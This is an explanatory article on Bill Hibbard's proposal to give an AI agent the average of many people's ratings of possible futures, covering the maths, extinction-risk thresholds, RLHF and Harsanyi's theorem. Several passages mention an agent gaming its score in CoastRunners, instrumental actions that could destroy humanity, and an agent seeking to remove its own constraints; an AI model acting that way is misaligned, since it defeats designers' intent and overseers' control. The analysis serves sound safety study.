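# Averaging many people's evaluations into one utility function for an AI agent

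## Why an AI agent would be given an average of many people's evaluations

An averaged utility function is a proposed goal for an AI system. Many people each rate every future the system could bring about on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system acts to make the average rating as high as it can. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sketched the idea in a 2012 conference paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, and developed it at length in his 2015 book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

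An evaluator is a person whose judgments enter the system's goal, and a rating is the number she gives to a future. No evaluator could rate every possible future, so in Hibbard's design the ratings come from model humans, which are simulations of individual people that the system learns by observing them. The design is still theoretical. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, describes the agent as computable in principle but not in practice. Companies that train language models do something looser but related when they pool many people's judgments about a model's outputs.

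### Utility and expected utility

In AI research, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. An action can usually lead to several outcomes, so the agent multiplies the number for each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

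Hibbard illustrates this with an armed police robot that sees a hitman aim a gun at someone. Hitman and victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. He sets the value of the worst outcome (both dead) at 0 and the best (both unhurt) at 1, and he makes the victim's fate count for four times as much as the hitman's. Suppose the robot holds fire. The hitman is then unhurt for certain, and the victim dies with probability 0.7 (an outcome worth 0.2), suffers a wound with probability 0.2 (worth 0.6) or escapes with probability 0.1 (worth 1). The expected utility of holding fire is

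0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.36.

The same sum for shooting comes to 0.764, so the robot shoots. Most of that value comes from the 0.7 chance that the hitman dies and the victim is unhurt, an outcome worth 0.8.

The arithmetic is routine, but the nine values it uses are ethical judgments, and whoever supplies them decides whether the robot shoots. For example, if the two lives count equally and the probabilities stay the same, shooting scores about 0.55 and holding fire scores 0.60, so the robot does not shoot.

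Why should numbers be able to capture what a person wants at all? The standard answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns one person's preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds, and it makes four assumptions:

- *Completeness*: she can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
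- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, at the same odds, does not change which of them she prefers.

Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of how utilities can be derived from preferences. Someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two. We raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, however.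 With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, and those numbers would describe the same preferences equally well. The theorem fixes a person's utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to average across people. Two holidaymakers can have identical preferences, including over lotteries, even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. The theorem gives no basis for adding one person's utilities to the other's.

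The assumptions have critics too. Completeness is doubtful when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, asks whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. People also violate independence without seeming foolish. In the economist Maurice Allais's example, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400, a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Removing a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure $2,400 to prefer the 34 per cent chance of $2,400 as well.

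Hibbard needs to assume only two of the theorem's four conditions, completeness and transitivity. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions, and one with circular preferences may find no action better than all the others. The other two conditions hold automatically because his evaluators rate outcomes and the agent itself accounts for the probabilities. An easily missed drawback is that a future an evaluator rates at 0.5 counts exactly as much as an even gamble between futures she rates at 0 and 1, whether or not she would accept that gamble.

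### From written rules to learned evaluations

Designers could try to write the values down themselves as rules, but it is hard to get the rules right. Hibbard points out that a utility function can include rules by scoring each future on how many of them the agent breaks, and how badly. He imagines a corporation whose AI server talks daily with all its customers and understands society better than any human does. Its chief executive sees that "maximize profits" is a dangerous instruction and adds that the server must not harm anyone. But it is unclear whether driving a hard bargain or lobbying counts as harm, and if the server is generous to everybody, the company fails and harms its shareholders, who lose their money. To settle such questions in advance, the executive would have to understand the server's model of society, which no human can do.

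Much simpler systems show the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

People also seem to know their own values less well than they think. Hibbard relies on a survey of the psychological literature by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, which describes an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women and chose the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men explained why they had chosen it. If people can fluently explain choices they never made, a written statement of their values is weak evidence of what those values are.

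He proposes learning values statistically instead, and argues for this by analogy with machine translation. Programs built on linguists' rules translated poorly because language has too many special cases, while programs that learned from large samples of real usage did better. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a related reason for learning values rather than writing them as rules: people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it.

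The analogy supports the claim that a machine could learn to predict what people value, but gives weaker support to the claim that the machine should act on the prediction. A translation program learns from examples that competent speakers mostly accept as correct, whereas a record of human choices also includes mistaken and cruel ones. Gabriel makes this objection to all such methods. Someone must still decide whose behaviour the system learns from, and whether the data should include plainly unethical people.

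The practice nearest to the idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and first train it further on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these choices the developers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives any response a score. The gap between two scores usually determines the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when they differ by one point. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to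 produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

Although annotators in this process judge pieces of text and Hibbard's evaluators judge whole futures, both methods produce one set of numbers to represent many people's judgments. Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual method treats disagreement among annotators as noise around a shared truth. When annotators really do disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to settling their dispute.

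### One evaluator or many

Hibbard rejects the simpler option of learning a single person's values, because a very powerful system that served one person's values would make that person a dictator. He concludes that there must be some way to combine the values of many people, although he grants that "no rigorous basis exists" for simply adding up their utilities.

This argument works by elimination, but it rules out only the extreme case of using one person's evaluations. There are many other arrangements between one person and everyone, some of which Hibbard discusses. The owners of a private system could count only their own evaluations, weighted in proportion to their shares, and he expects extreme inequality to follow. Or each person could have a separate AI. He has some sympathy for this more libertarian approach, but fears that systems with conflicting goals would compete in ways dangerous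 to humans, and that safety limits on them would be hard to enforce. He also acknowledges that a single system would hold absolute power over humanity, and so would greatly tempt anyone in a position to abuse it.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute identifies three general reasons in the literature for drawing on many people's views. First, people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so programmers should not impose their own ethics on everyone else. Second, some designers would rather have society settle ethical questions for them. Third, a group may judge better than an individual. Hibbard's view that averaging filters out the inconsistencies in each person's ratings is a version of the third reason.

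Baum thinks these arguments are weaker than they seem. Calling a judgment "better" requires a standard, and if that standard comes from the crowd, the argument is circular. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so a prejudice that most evaluators share remains in the result. Designers who hope to avoid ethics cannot, because society has as many aggregate views as there are ways of computing one.

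### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum sorts the decisions that designers must make into three kinds: standing (who is counted), measurement (how the system finds out what each of those people values), and aggregation (how it combines the results). Elections and markets involve the same decisions, as Baum (2024) notes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which discusses how interested parties can bias each one.

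| Scheme | Standing | Measurement | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Eligible voters | Ballots | A counting rule, such as first-past-the-post or ranked choice |
| Market | People with money to spend | Purchases | Wealthier people count for more |
| Hibbard's averaged utility function | Humans alive when the agent starts to act | Ratings by model humans | The mean of all ratings |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Annotators | Choices between pairs of responses | One reward model for all the choices |

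Baum argues that designers cannot leave these questions to the people concerned or to the AI, since any process for answering them already needs a list of participants and a way of counting their views. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe that work on aligning AI with human values often combines people's views only implicitly, so a choice of this kind can be made without anyone noticing or defending it.

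Whose preferences an AI agent learns from matters even in mundane cases. A self-driving car might learn its driving style from its passengers, who like to arrive quickly. One study that Baum cites found that such a car's energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how it was programmed. Across a worldwide fleet, that difference amounts to a great deal of pollution, which affects people whose preferences were not counted when the car learned to drive.

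### Ratings, votes and welfare

Hibbard compares the 0-to-1 limit on ratings to "one person, one vote", but he notes two differences from voting. First, the agent consults model humans, because there are far too many possible futures for real people to assess. Second, the agent does the predicting. In a referendum on a dam, voters have to guess what the dam will do, whereas here the evaluators only rate the valley with and without the dam, and the agent works out which decision leads to which valley. This is an improvement if the agent forecasts better than voters do, but the decision then depends on the agent's accuracy.

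Ratings also show how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, which an ordinary ballot leaves out. Suppose two evaluators rate the future with the dam at 0.6 and the future without it at 0.5, while a third, whose village would be flooded, rates them at 0.1 and 0.9. The dam would win a majority vote by two to one. But the average ratings are about 0.43 with the dam and 0.63 without it, so the agent doesn't build it.

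Averaging ratings is also different from averaging welfare, or how well people's lives actually go. An evaluator may give a high rating to a future in which a distant forest survives, even though she will never visit it and its survival does nothing for her health or comfort. A measurement of her welfare would not count the forest. Baum also notes that people do not necessarily value what is good for them. An evaluator who misjudges her own interests may give a high rating to a future that would ruin her health, and her rating would then push the agent towards that future. Hibbard still prefers ratings because an objective measure of well-being would need rules, and perhaps other people to apply them, and he thinks both are open to ambiguity and corruption.

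## The averaged utility function, step by step

Hibbard's design addresses a circular problem. An AI system needs great learning ability to work out what people value, but a system with that much ability is dangerous until it has done so. In 2012 Hibbard proposed splitting the work between two agents. The first only learns, and the second starts acting in the world only after the first has produced a model of it, including models of the people in it.

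### The agent that only learns

The learning agent receives a long record of actions and observations and looks for the program that best explains it. Each program is a simulation of the world with some randomness. Its score is the probability that it would produce the record, multiplied by a prior probability that is smaller for longer programs. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 would produce the record 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that stores the record would reproduce it with certainty, but it would be about as long as the record, so its prior is tiny. No program longer than this one can beat its score, so the search is finite in principle.

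The record has to include actions, since the model must cover how people respond to what an AI does. But the learning agent must not act while it is still learning. Hibbard therefore uses surrogate agents, a large number of separate AI systems that each talk with one person. The learning agent observes these conversations, along with people's interactions with one another and with physical objects, for as long as its designers choose. Because each surrogate knows only one person and never communicates with the others, Hibbard expects none of them to build the model of society that makes the corporate server in his earlier example dangerous.

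Hibbard proves that the learning agent will report its best model accurately and do nothing else. A false report cannot improve a program's score, because the score depends only on the program and the record, and the record is complete before the agent reports. The agent also does not predict what people will do with its report, so it cannot plan for their reactions.

This proof concerns the agent's incentives and does not show whether the best-scoring program is right about anyone's values. The 2012 design also assumes that many "safe, human-level" surrogates are available. Keeping them apart limits what they can do to society, but not what one of them can do to the person it talks to.

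### From one rating to the average

The acting agent takes over the finished model. To evaluate a possible future, it runs the simulation forward and asks each model human for a number between 0 and 1. Equation 7.7 in Hibbard's book defines the rating of a single evaluator:

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) ÷ Σ P(z″ | z′)

Both sums run over every z″ in a set Z″. The symbols have these meanings:

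- d is one evaluator.
- z′ is one possible course of events in the simulated world, up to some moment in the future.
- h_d(z′) is the part of those events that d experiences.
- u_d(z′) stands for d's values as they are at the end of z′, so the left-hand side is the rating that d gives to her own experience.
- z″ is a continuation of z′ in which the agent asks d for a number and she replies within a time limit. Z″ is the set of all such continuations.
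- w(z″) is the number she gives.
- P(z″ | z′) is the probability, according to the learned model, that events continue as in z″.

The formula is a weighted average because the simulation is partly random, so the same model human may answer differently on different runs. Suppose she answers 0.9 with probability 0.6, answers 0.7 with probability 0.2, and otherwise fails to answer in time. Her rating is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85. Dividing by 0.8, the probability that she answers, excludes the runs without an answer. For young children and others who cannot judge futures competently, the agent asks the model of a parent or guardian.

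Equation 7.8 then averages across people:

u_q(h′, z′) = Σ u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) ÷ |D|

In the plainest form of the averaged utility function, the sum runs over every d in D, the list of evaluators, and |D| is the number of people on it. The learned model is q, and h′ is the record of actions and observations the agent would have by that time.

One more step is necessary because the agent never sees z′ directly. It has only its record h′, and several courses of events may fit the same record. So it weights the average for each one by its probability:

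u(h′) = Σ P(z′ | h′, q) u_q(h′, z′)

Here the sum runs over every z′ that fits h′. Suppose the record leaves the agent 90 per cent sure that a town's water is clean. If the evaluators' average is 0.7 when the water is clean and 0.2 when it is contaminated, the value of the record is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

An agent could do well by deceiving itself if its utility function scored its observations, although that would be simpler. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) considers a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent choose what it observes. An agent designed to seek pleasant observations will use the box, but one whose utility depends on the state of the world has a reason not to, because false observations make its actions less effective. In one small example, the agent scores a point whenever its action matches the next value of an observed variable, and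 it can predict that value on three steps out of four. It averages 0.875 points a step with accurate observations and 0.5 with the box switched on. Hibbard has shown this for particular examples but has no general proof.

### Two futures, P and Q

The agent repeats this valuation at every time step and adds up the results, giving slightly less weight to later ones. Hibbard wants the discount to be very small, so that long-term consequences count almost fully. If a future keeps the same average rating throughout, its total is that rating multiplied by a constant, so such futures can be compared by their ratings alone. The numbers below are long-run ratings of this kind.

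Suppose there are three evaluators, Ann, Ben and Cara, and the agent can bring about either of two futures.

| Evaluator | Future P | Future Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Cara | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The agent picks P. Ann gains 0.35 and Ben gains 0.25 from P over Q, which together outweigh Cara's loss of 0.45. Cara has no veto, because even if she rated P at 0, its mean would still be about 0.57 and the agent would still choose it.

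Hibbard's final formula differs from equation 7.8 in several ways. The ratings come from models of people as they are now, because an agent that relied on future ratings could raise them by changing people. The list of evaluators stays fixed while the agent compares futures, so the agent gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please. Hibbard applies a concave transformation to the ratings, so raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. He limits ratings to between 0 and 1 to put everybody on the same scale.

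### Who predicts and who judges

Ann, Ben and Cara supply only the six ratings, and the agent's forecasts can change its decision even if those ratings stay the same. Suppose the action that aims at P succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise leads to a future that all three rate at 0.3. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the agent now prefers an action that is certain to lead to Q.

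Hibbard expects the agent's forecasts to give earlier warning of bad outcomes. In a figure caption he writes that "models of humans vote on possible futures", but a model is harder to correct than a vote. A voter who regrets her choice can vote differently next time, whereas Cara may never learn that her model rated anything, and she has no direct way to correct it if it misrepresents her. Hibbard replies that long-married couples can predict each other's tastes, and that a very capable AI should manage the same after watching someone for long enough. This argument is persuasive for familiar matters such as food or housing, but weaker for futures unlike anything Cara has met, because she has no past behaviour there to check the model against.

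In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser 2015), Hibbard gives a reason for wanting such a system anyway. He expects technology to make some minds so much more intelligent than others that ordinary people will be unable to follow public policy debates. They may then lose their direct say in government, and AI systems that maximise a utility function built from everyone's values "may take the place of direct democracy".

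The division of labour also has a problem, because the agent knows how a situation came about but the human who is supposed to judge it may not. In equation 7.7 the model human rates her recent experience, and in the final version she looks at a short stretch of time at the end of a simulated future. Many people care about a situation's history as well as what it is like. A prosperous town might look the same whether its people built it or drove out the previous inhabitants, and an evaluator who sees only a short stretch may not be able to tell which happened.

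### Extinction and what a large majority abhors

An agent with almost any goal may find it useful to gather resources or disable threats. Hibbard calls such actions unintended instrumental actions when the agent's designers did not want them. A standard example is a machine that destroys humanity while collecting computing power to calculate pi. Hibbard argued in 2012 that his agent would take such an action only if it raised the agent's utility. He reasoned that because "every sane human assigns nearly minimal value to human extinction", the average value is also nearly minimal, so no unintended instrumental action would cause extinction. He said that, for similar reasons, the agent would not take unintended instrumental actions that a large majority of people abhor.

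An agent that maximizes average utility can still take an action that most people abhor, because an option with a low average wins if the others are lower. If 80 of 100 evaluators rate an action at 0 and the other 20 rate it at 1, its average is 0.20. If everybody rates the only alternative at 0.15, the agent takes the first action. Compared with the alternative, the 80 lose 0.15 each, or 12 points in total, while the other 20 gain 0.85 each, or 17 points.

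An alternative that everyone rates at 0.15 need not be a catastrophe. If evaluators reserve 1 for the best future a very powerful AI could create, some may rate life today near the bottom of the scale. In his book, Hibbard states the claim more cautiously. He assumes that the agent predicts outcomes and models people accurately, and infers that it will avoid futures that a significant majority dislike. But the 80 people lose even if the agent makes no mistakes.

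With extinction the trouble comes from risk. Suppose everyone rates extinction at 0.02, and the agent can choose between a future that they rate at 0.6 and a gamble. The gamble has a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of a future that they rate at 0.7. Its expected value is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.632,

so the agent gambles. It would do so at any extinction risk below about 15 per cent. Rating extinction at exactly 0 would only lower that limit to about 14 per cent.

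This result comes from maximising expected utility, not from averaging, since the evaluators all agree. The continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires that some gamble between extinction and the better future be exactly as good as the safe option. A gamble with a smaller risk of extinction is then better than the safe option. Refusing any risk of extinction, whatever the gain, would violate the condition.

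The concave transformation in Hibbard's full formula moves these thresholds but doesn't remove them. For example, taking the square root of each rating reverses both results. But the agent sides with the 20 again if everyone rates the alternative at 0.03, and it gambles again if everyone rates the better future at 0.72.

For the plain average, the claim about majorities depends on what other options the agent has. If 80 per cent of evaluators rate an action at 0, its average cannot exceed 0.20, so the agent will avoid it whenever an alternative averages more than that. If 99 per cent rate it at 0, an alternative above 0.01 is enough. The claim is therefore fairly safe when nearly all evaluators abhor the action, and much less so when 80 per cent do.

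The agent avoids certain extinction as long as it predicts correctly and has some option with a higher average. To limit the risk of extinction, the designers could get the ratings by asking evaluators about gambles. Someone who would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to move from the safe future to the better one would have to rate those two futures almost equally. The agent would then have almost nothing to gain from a 10 per cent risk. Hibbard's agent never asks about gambles, so ratings of 0.7 and 0.6 may mean only that evaluators find one future somewhat nicer.

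Another option is a rule that caps the probability of extinction regardless of the average. But Hibbard warns that an agent which maximises utility under a constraint will look for ways to remove the constraint.

Both the original argument and these repairs assume that nearly everybody puts extinction near the bottom. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, argued over this premise. Hibbard maintained that every reasonable person gives extinction the lowest possible value. Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute for AI safety, made three objections, which appear later in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*:

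- Most people think that some fates are worse than death.
- Some people would prefer a painless extinction to the status quo, including many negative utilitarians, who think that what matters is reducing suffering.
- Nobody knows how to specify "human" precisely enough for a very powerful machine to protect the right thing.

The first objection is especially strong on a scale that stops at 0. An evaluator who gives 0 to a world of endless torture may have to rate extinction well above 0 to express the difference. Hibbard had said that extinction would get the lowest value over "a broad range" of ways to turn people's values into a utility function. In reply to Muehlhauser, he withdrew the word "broad" and said the question was how narrow the target is.

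Surveys only partly support the premise. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports a survey of 183 Americans in which 78 per cent judged human extinction to be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports surveys in the United States and China about extinction within the next 100 years. Between 66 and 70 per cent of respondents called it bad, 21 to 27 per cent called it neither good nor bad, and 6.5 to 9 per cent called it good.

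Suppose that "bad" means a rating of 0, "neither" 0.5 and "good" 1. Extinction then averages about 0.20, and in the gamble above the agent would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. The conversion is crude, and model humans who had just looked round an empty planet might answer differently from people filling in a questionnaire. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the claim about "every sane human".

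Hibbard thought hostility between groups was a harder problem than extinction. Some groups want others subjugated or dead, and he suggested in the dialogue that designers might need "semantic surgery" to filter such wishes out of the utility function. Equation 7.8 includes no such filter, and it is unclear who would decide which wishes to remove.

### Limits that Hibbard concedes

Since no real machine could compute the equations exactly, Hibbard suggests sampling a small share of the possible courses of events and using simpler, separate models of individual people. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he says a later version of the agent, which learns from experience to predict the value of its own actions, would also need approximations.

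Approximation errors are a particular problem for an agent that maximises utility, because it picks the future with the highest estimate. If an error makes a bad future look good, the agent can choose that future. Hibbard would delay the switch to the acting agent until the estimated errors fall below a set threshold. He would also first test designs in a simulated world, where people could inspect the futures the agent steers towards. He offers no proof that the acting agent is safe, and he expects a proposal this complex to contain mistakes.

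In the final version, model humans learn about a future by exploring it. The agent connects two copies of the simulation, one at the present and one at the future moment. The present-day model human sees and hears the future, controls where she goes in it, and then rates it with a number. Hibbard concedes that this is less accurate than living there, but thinks it reasonable that people in the aggregate will give low ratings to catastrophes they can see. That seems right for a famine or a war, but boredom or loneliness that takes years to set in would be much easier to miss on a short visit.

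The design is also, in his words, "extremely intrusive", because the agent has to know every person well enough to predict how she would rate any conceivable outcome. He suggests a contract in which people agree to be modelled in return for having their values count. Someone who refused to talk to a surrogate would still count, though the agent's model of her might be less accurate. Someone who refused to be modelled at all would have no direct influence on the agent, and her only protection would be the compassion of others. These terms are harsh, because the agent's decisions would affect her whether or not she agreed.

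### The comparison with Stuart Russell

The 2012 paper won a prize for the best safety paper at its conference but, by Hibbard's account, was then largely forgotten. Hibbard returned to it in October 2019, after the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*. The book rests on three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Hibbard sees close parallels in his own design. His agent maximises a sum of modelled human utilities, has no information about them before the learning stage, and learns them from its interactions with people. Russell also suggests that a machine could in principle learn a separate preference model for each of the world's billions of people, which is what Hibbard's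 learning agent is meant to do.

The match is weakest on uncertainty. Russell advises always leaving some probability for any logically possible preferences, and Hibbard says that his agent does this through Bayesian reasoning. In his equations, however, the agent uses that reasoning to select the single best-scoring program. That program can assign probabilities to Cara's possible answers, but the agent discards every other program, including any that model her as caring about something else entirely. It reconsiders them only when it next relearns its model.

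Russell suggests letting people inspect possible futures through films of possible lives, while Hibbard, who spent much of his career writing visualisation software for scientists, prefers simulations that people can explore. Hibbard acknowledges that he overlooked research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, in his own paper. He also calls the concave transformation "a hack" and adds that there seem to be no good theoretical answers about human utility values.

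## Why add utilities at all: Harsanyi's theorem and its premises

Hibbard knew of no rigorous basis for adding up different people's utilities. The closest is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Before him, utilitarians had mostly taken addition for granted. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects over everyone it affects, but never argued for summing in particular.

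### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns lotteries over social outcomes, with odds that everyone accepts. It has three premises:

- *Individuals*: each person's preferences among the lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
- *Society*: society's preferences among the lotteries satisfy the same four conditions.
- *Pareto indifference*: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

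"Society" here means whoever ranks the options on everybody's behalf, which could be a planner, a parliament or an AI agent. Take any utility functions U₁ to Uₙ that represent the n people's preferences by expected utility, and any W that does the same for society. Then there are constants a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Each a is one person's weight. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that these premises allow weights of any sign, so society could treat Ann's gains as losses. Excluding that requires a stronger premise, strict Pareto: if somebody prefers the first of two lotteries and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first. The weights can then all be positive.

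### A proof for two people

Every lottery is a point on a graph with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. If two lotteries share a point, Ann and Ben are both indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference so is society. Society's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on where its point lies.

If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, the combined lottery lies halfway along the straight line between their points, because Ann and Ben both go by expected utility. Society also goes by expected utility, so the combined lottery's social utility is halfway between those of the two lotteries. The same reasoning works for any odds, so social utility must change at a constant rate along every straight line on the graph, which makes it a tilted plane. The height of a plane is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant.

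*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gets the same result from one comparison. Give Ann and Ben each a utility of 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. Let social utility be 0 when both get their worst, 1 when both get their best, 0.7 when Ann gets her best and Ben his worst, and 0.3 in the reverse case. We want to find x, the social utility of an outcome worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.4 to Ben.

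One coin toss leads either to that outcome, with 0.8 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben, or to the worst outcome for both. Another leads either to 0.8 for Ann and 0 for Ben, or to 0 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. Both tosses give Ann an expected utility of 0.4 and Ben 0.2, so society is indifferent between them. Society values the first toss at x ÷ 2. In the second, Ann and Ben are each indifferent between the result with 0.8 for Ann and 0 for Ben and an 80 per cent chance of the outcome that society values at 0.7, with the worst for both otherwise. Society therefore values that result at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. By the same argument, it values the result with 0 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben at 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Hence x ÷ 2 = (0.56 + 0.12) ÷ 2, and x = 0.68.

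This version assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption, which he did not state until 1992. The theorem still holds without it, but the weights may no longer be unique. For example, if Ann and Ben have identical preferences, it makes no difference how society divides the weight between them.

### Why the weights need not be equal

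The premises are as consistent with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as with 0.5 and 0.5. The weights also mean little until the units are fixed. If Ben's utilities run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, his weight must fall from 0.3 to 0.03 to keep society's ranking the same. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 0.7 and Ben's by 0.3 turns the formula into a plain sum, so anyone can get equal weights by choosing the scales.

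Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers might weight people differently. He later proposed choosing each person's utility scale so that the weights are equal. Mongin and Pivato observe that none of the theorem's premises justifies this step.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a premise that justifies equal weights: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Swapping Ann's level with Ben's must then leave the total unchanged, so a rise from one level to another must add the same amount whether Ann or Ben gets it. This requires a single scale for both of them. But the premise makes sense only if we can tell when Ann and Ben are at the same level, and their preferences among lotteries do not reveal that. Hibbard stipulates a common unit by limiting utilities to the range 0 to 1, and his equal weighting is a separate ethical choice.

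### Objections to the premises

Real people often violate the conditions on individuals, as in Allais's example. A commenter on the online forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* objected that humans do not have preferences of the required kind. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Another commenter replied that the extrapolation would presumably produce rational preferences first. That would make the premise true, but the preferences would then depend partly on the method of extrapolation. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) prove a related theorem without this premise. Neither individuals nor society have to satisfy expected utility theory, and they regard the resulting social rankings as still utilitarian in flavour.

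The conditions on society are more controversial. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, rejects completeness for any AI system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives. He argues that some objectives cannot be traded off against each other, and that such a system should be able to treat two outcomes as incomparable. When it does, it could do nothing, ask a human or choose at random, but Eckersley concedes that no option is ideal. The case for adding utilities still partly holds without completeness, because economists have proved versions of Harsanyi's theorem for incomplete preferences, in which a set of utility functions replaces each single one.

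In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticized the independence condition. Suppose Ann and Ben both want something that only one of them can have. Society can toss a coin for it or give it to Ann.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss: Ann's utility | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss: Ben's utility | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to Ann: Ann's utility | 1 | 1 |
| Give it to Ann: Ben's utility | 0 | 0 |

The utilities add up to 1 in every case, so a society that adds them with equal weights is indifferent. Diamond thought society should toss the coin, which gives Ben a fair chance. But if "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" are equally good, independence implies that a toss between them is no better than either.

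Harsanyi replied that society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this begs the question, since the example is meant to test what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" has already decided who is Ann and who is Ben, so another toss adds no fairness. This works only if a chance of having been someone else is as good as a chance of getting the thing, which Ben might reasonably deny.

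An agent that averages ratings could still favour the coin toss if evaluators gave a higher rating to a future in which Ben had lost a fair draw than to one in which nobody had considered him. In Hibbard's design, though, a model human who sees only the end result may not learn there was a draw.

The forum discussion includes a bargaining version of Diamond's case. One agent wants the universe made into paperclips and another wants it made into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If an AI is to leave neither agent worse off than fighting would, it must prefer an even lottery to either certain outcome, which violates independence. Someone suggested tossing a coin first and then building an AI that serves the winner. This gives each agent an even chance, but only because they agreed on the lottery before the AI existed.

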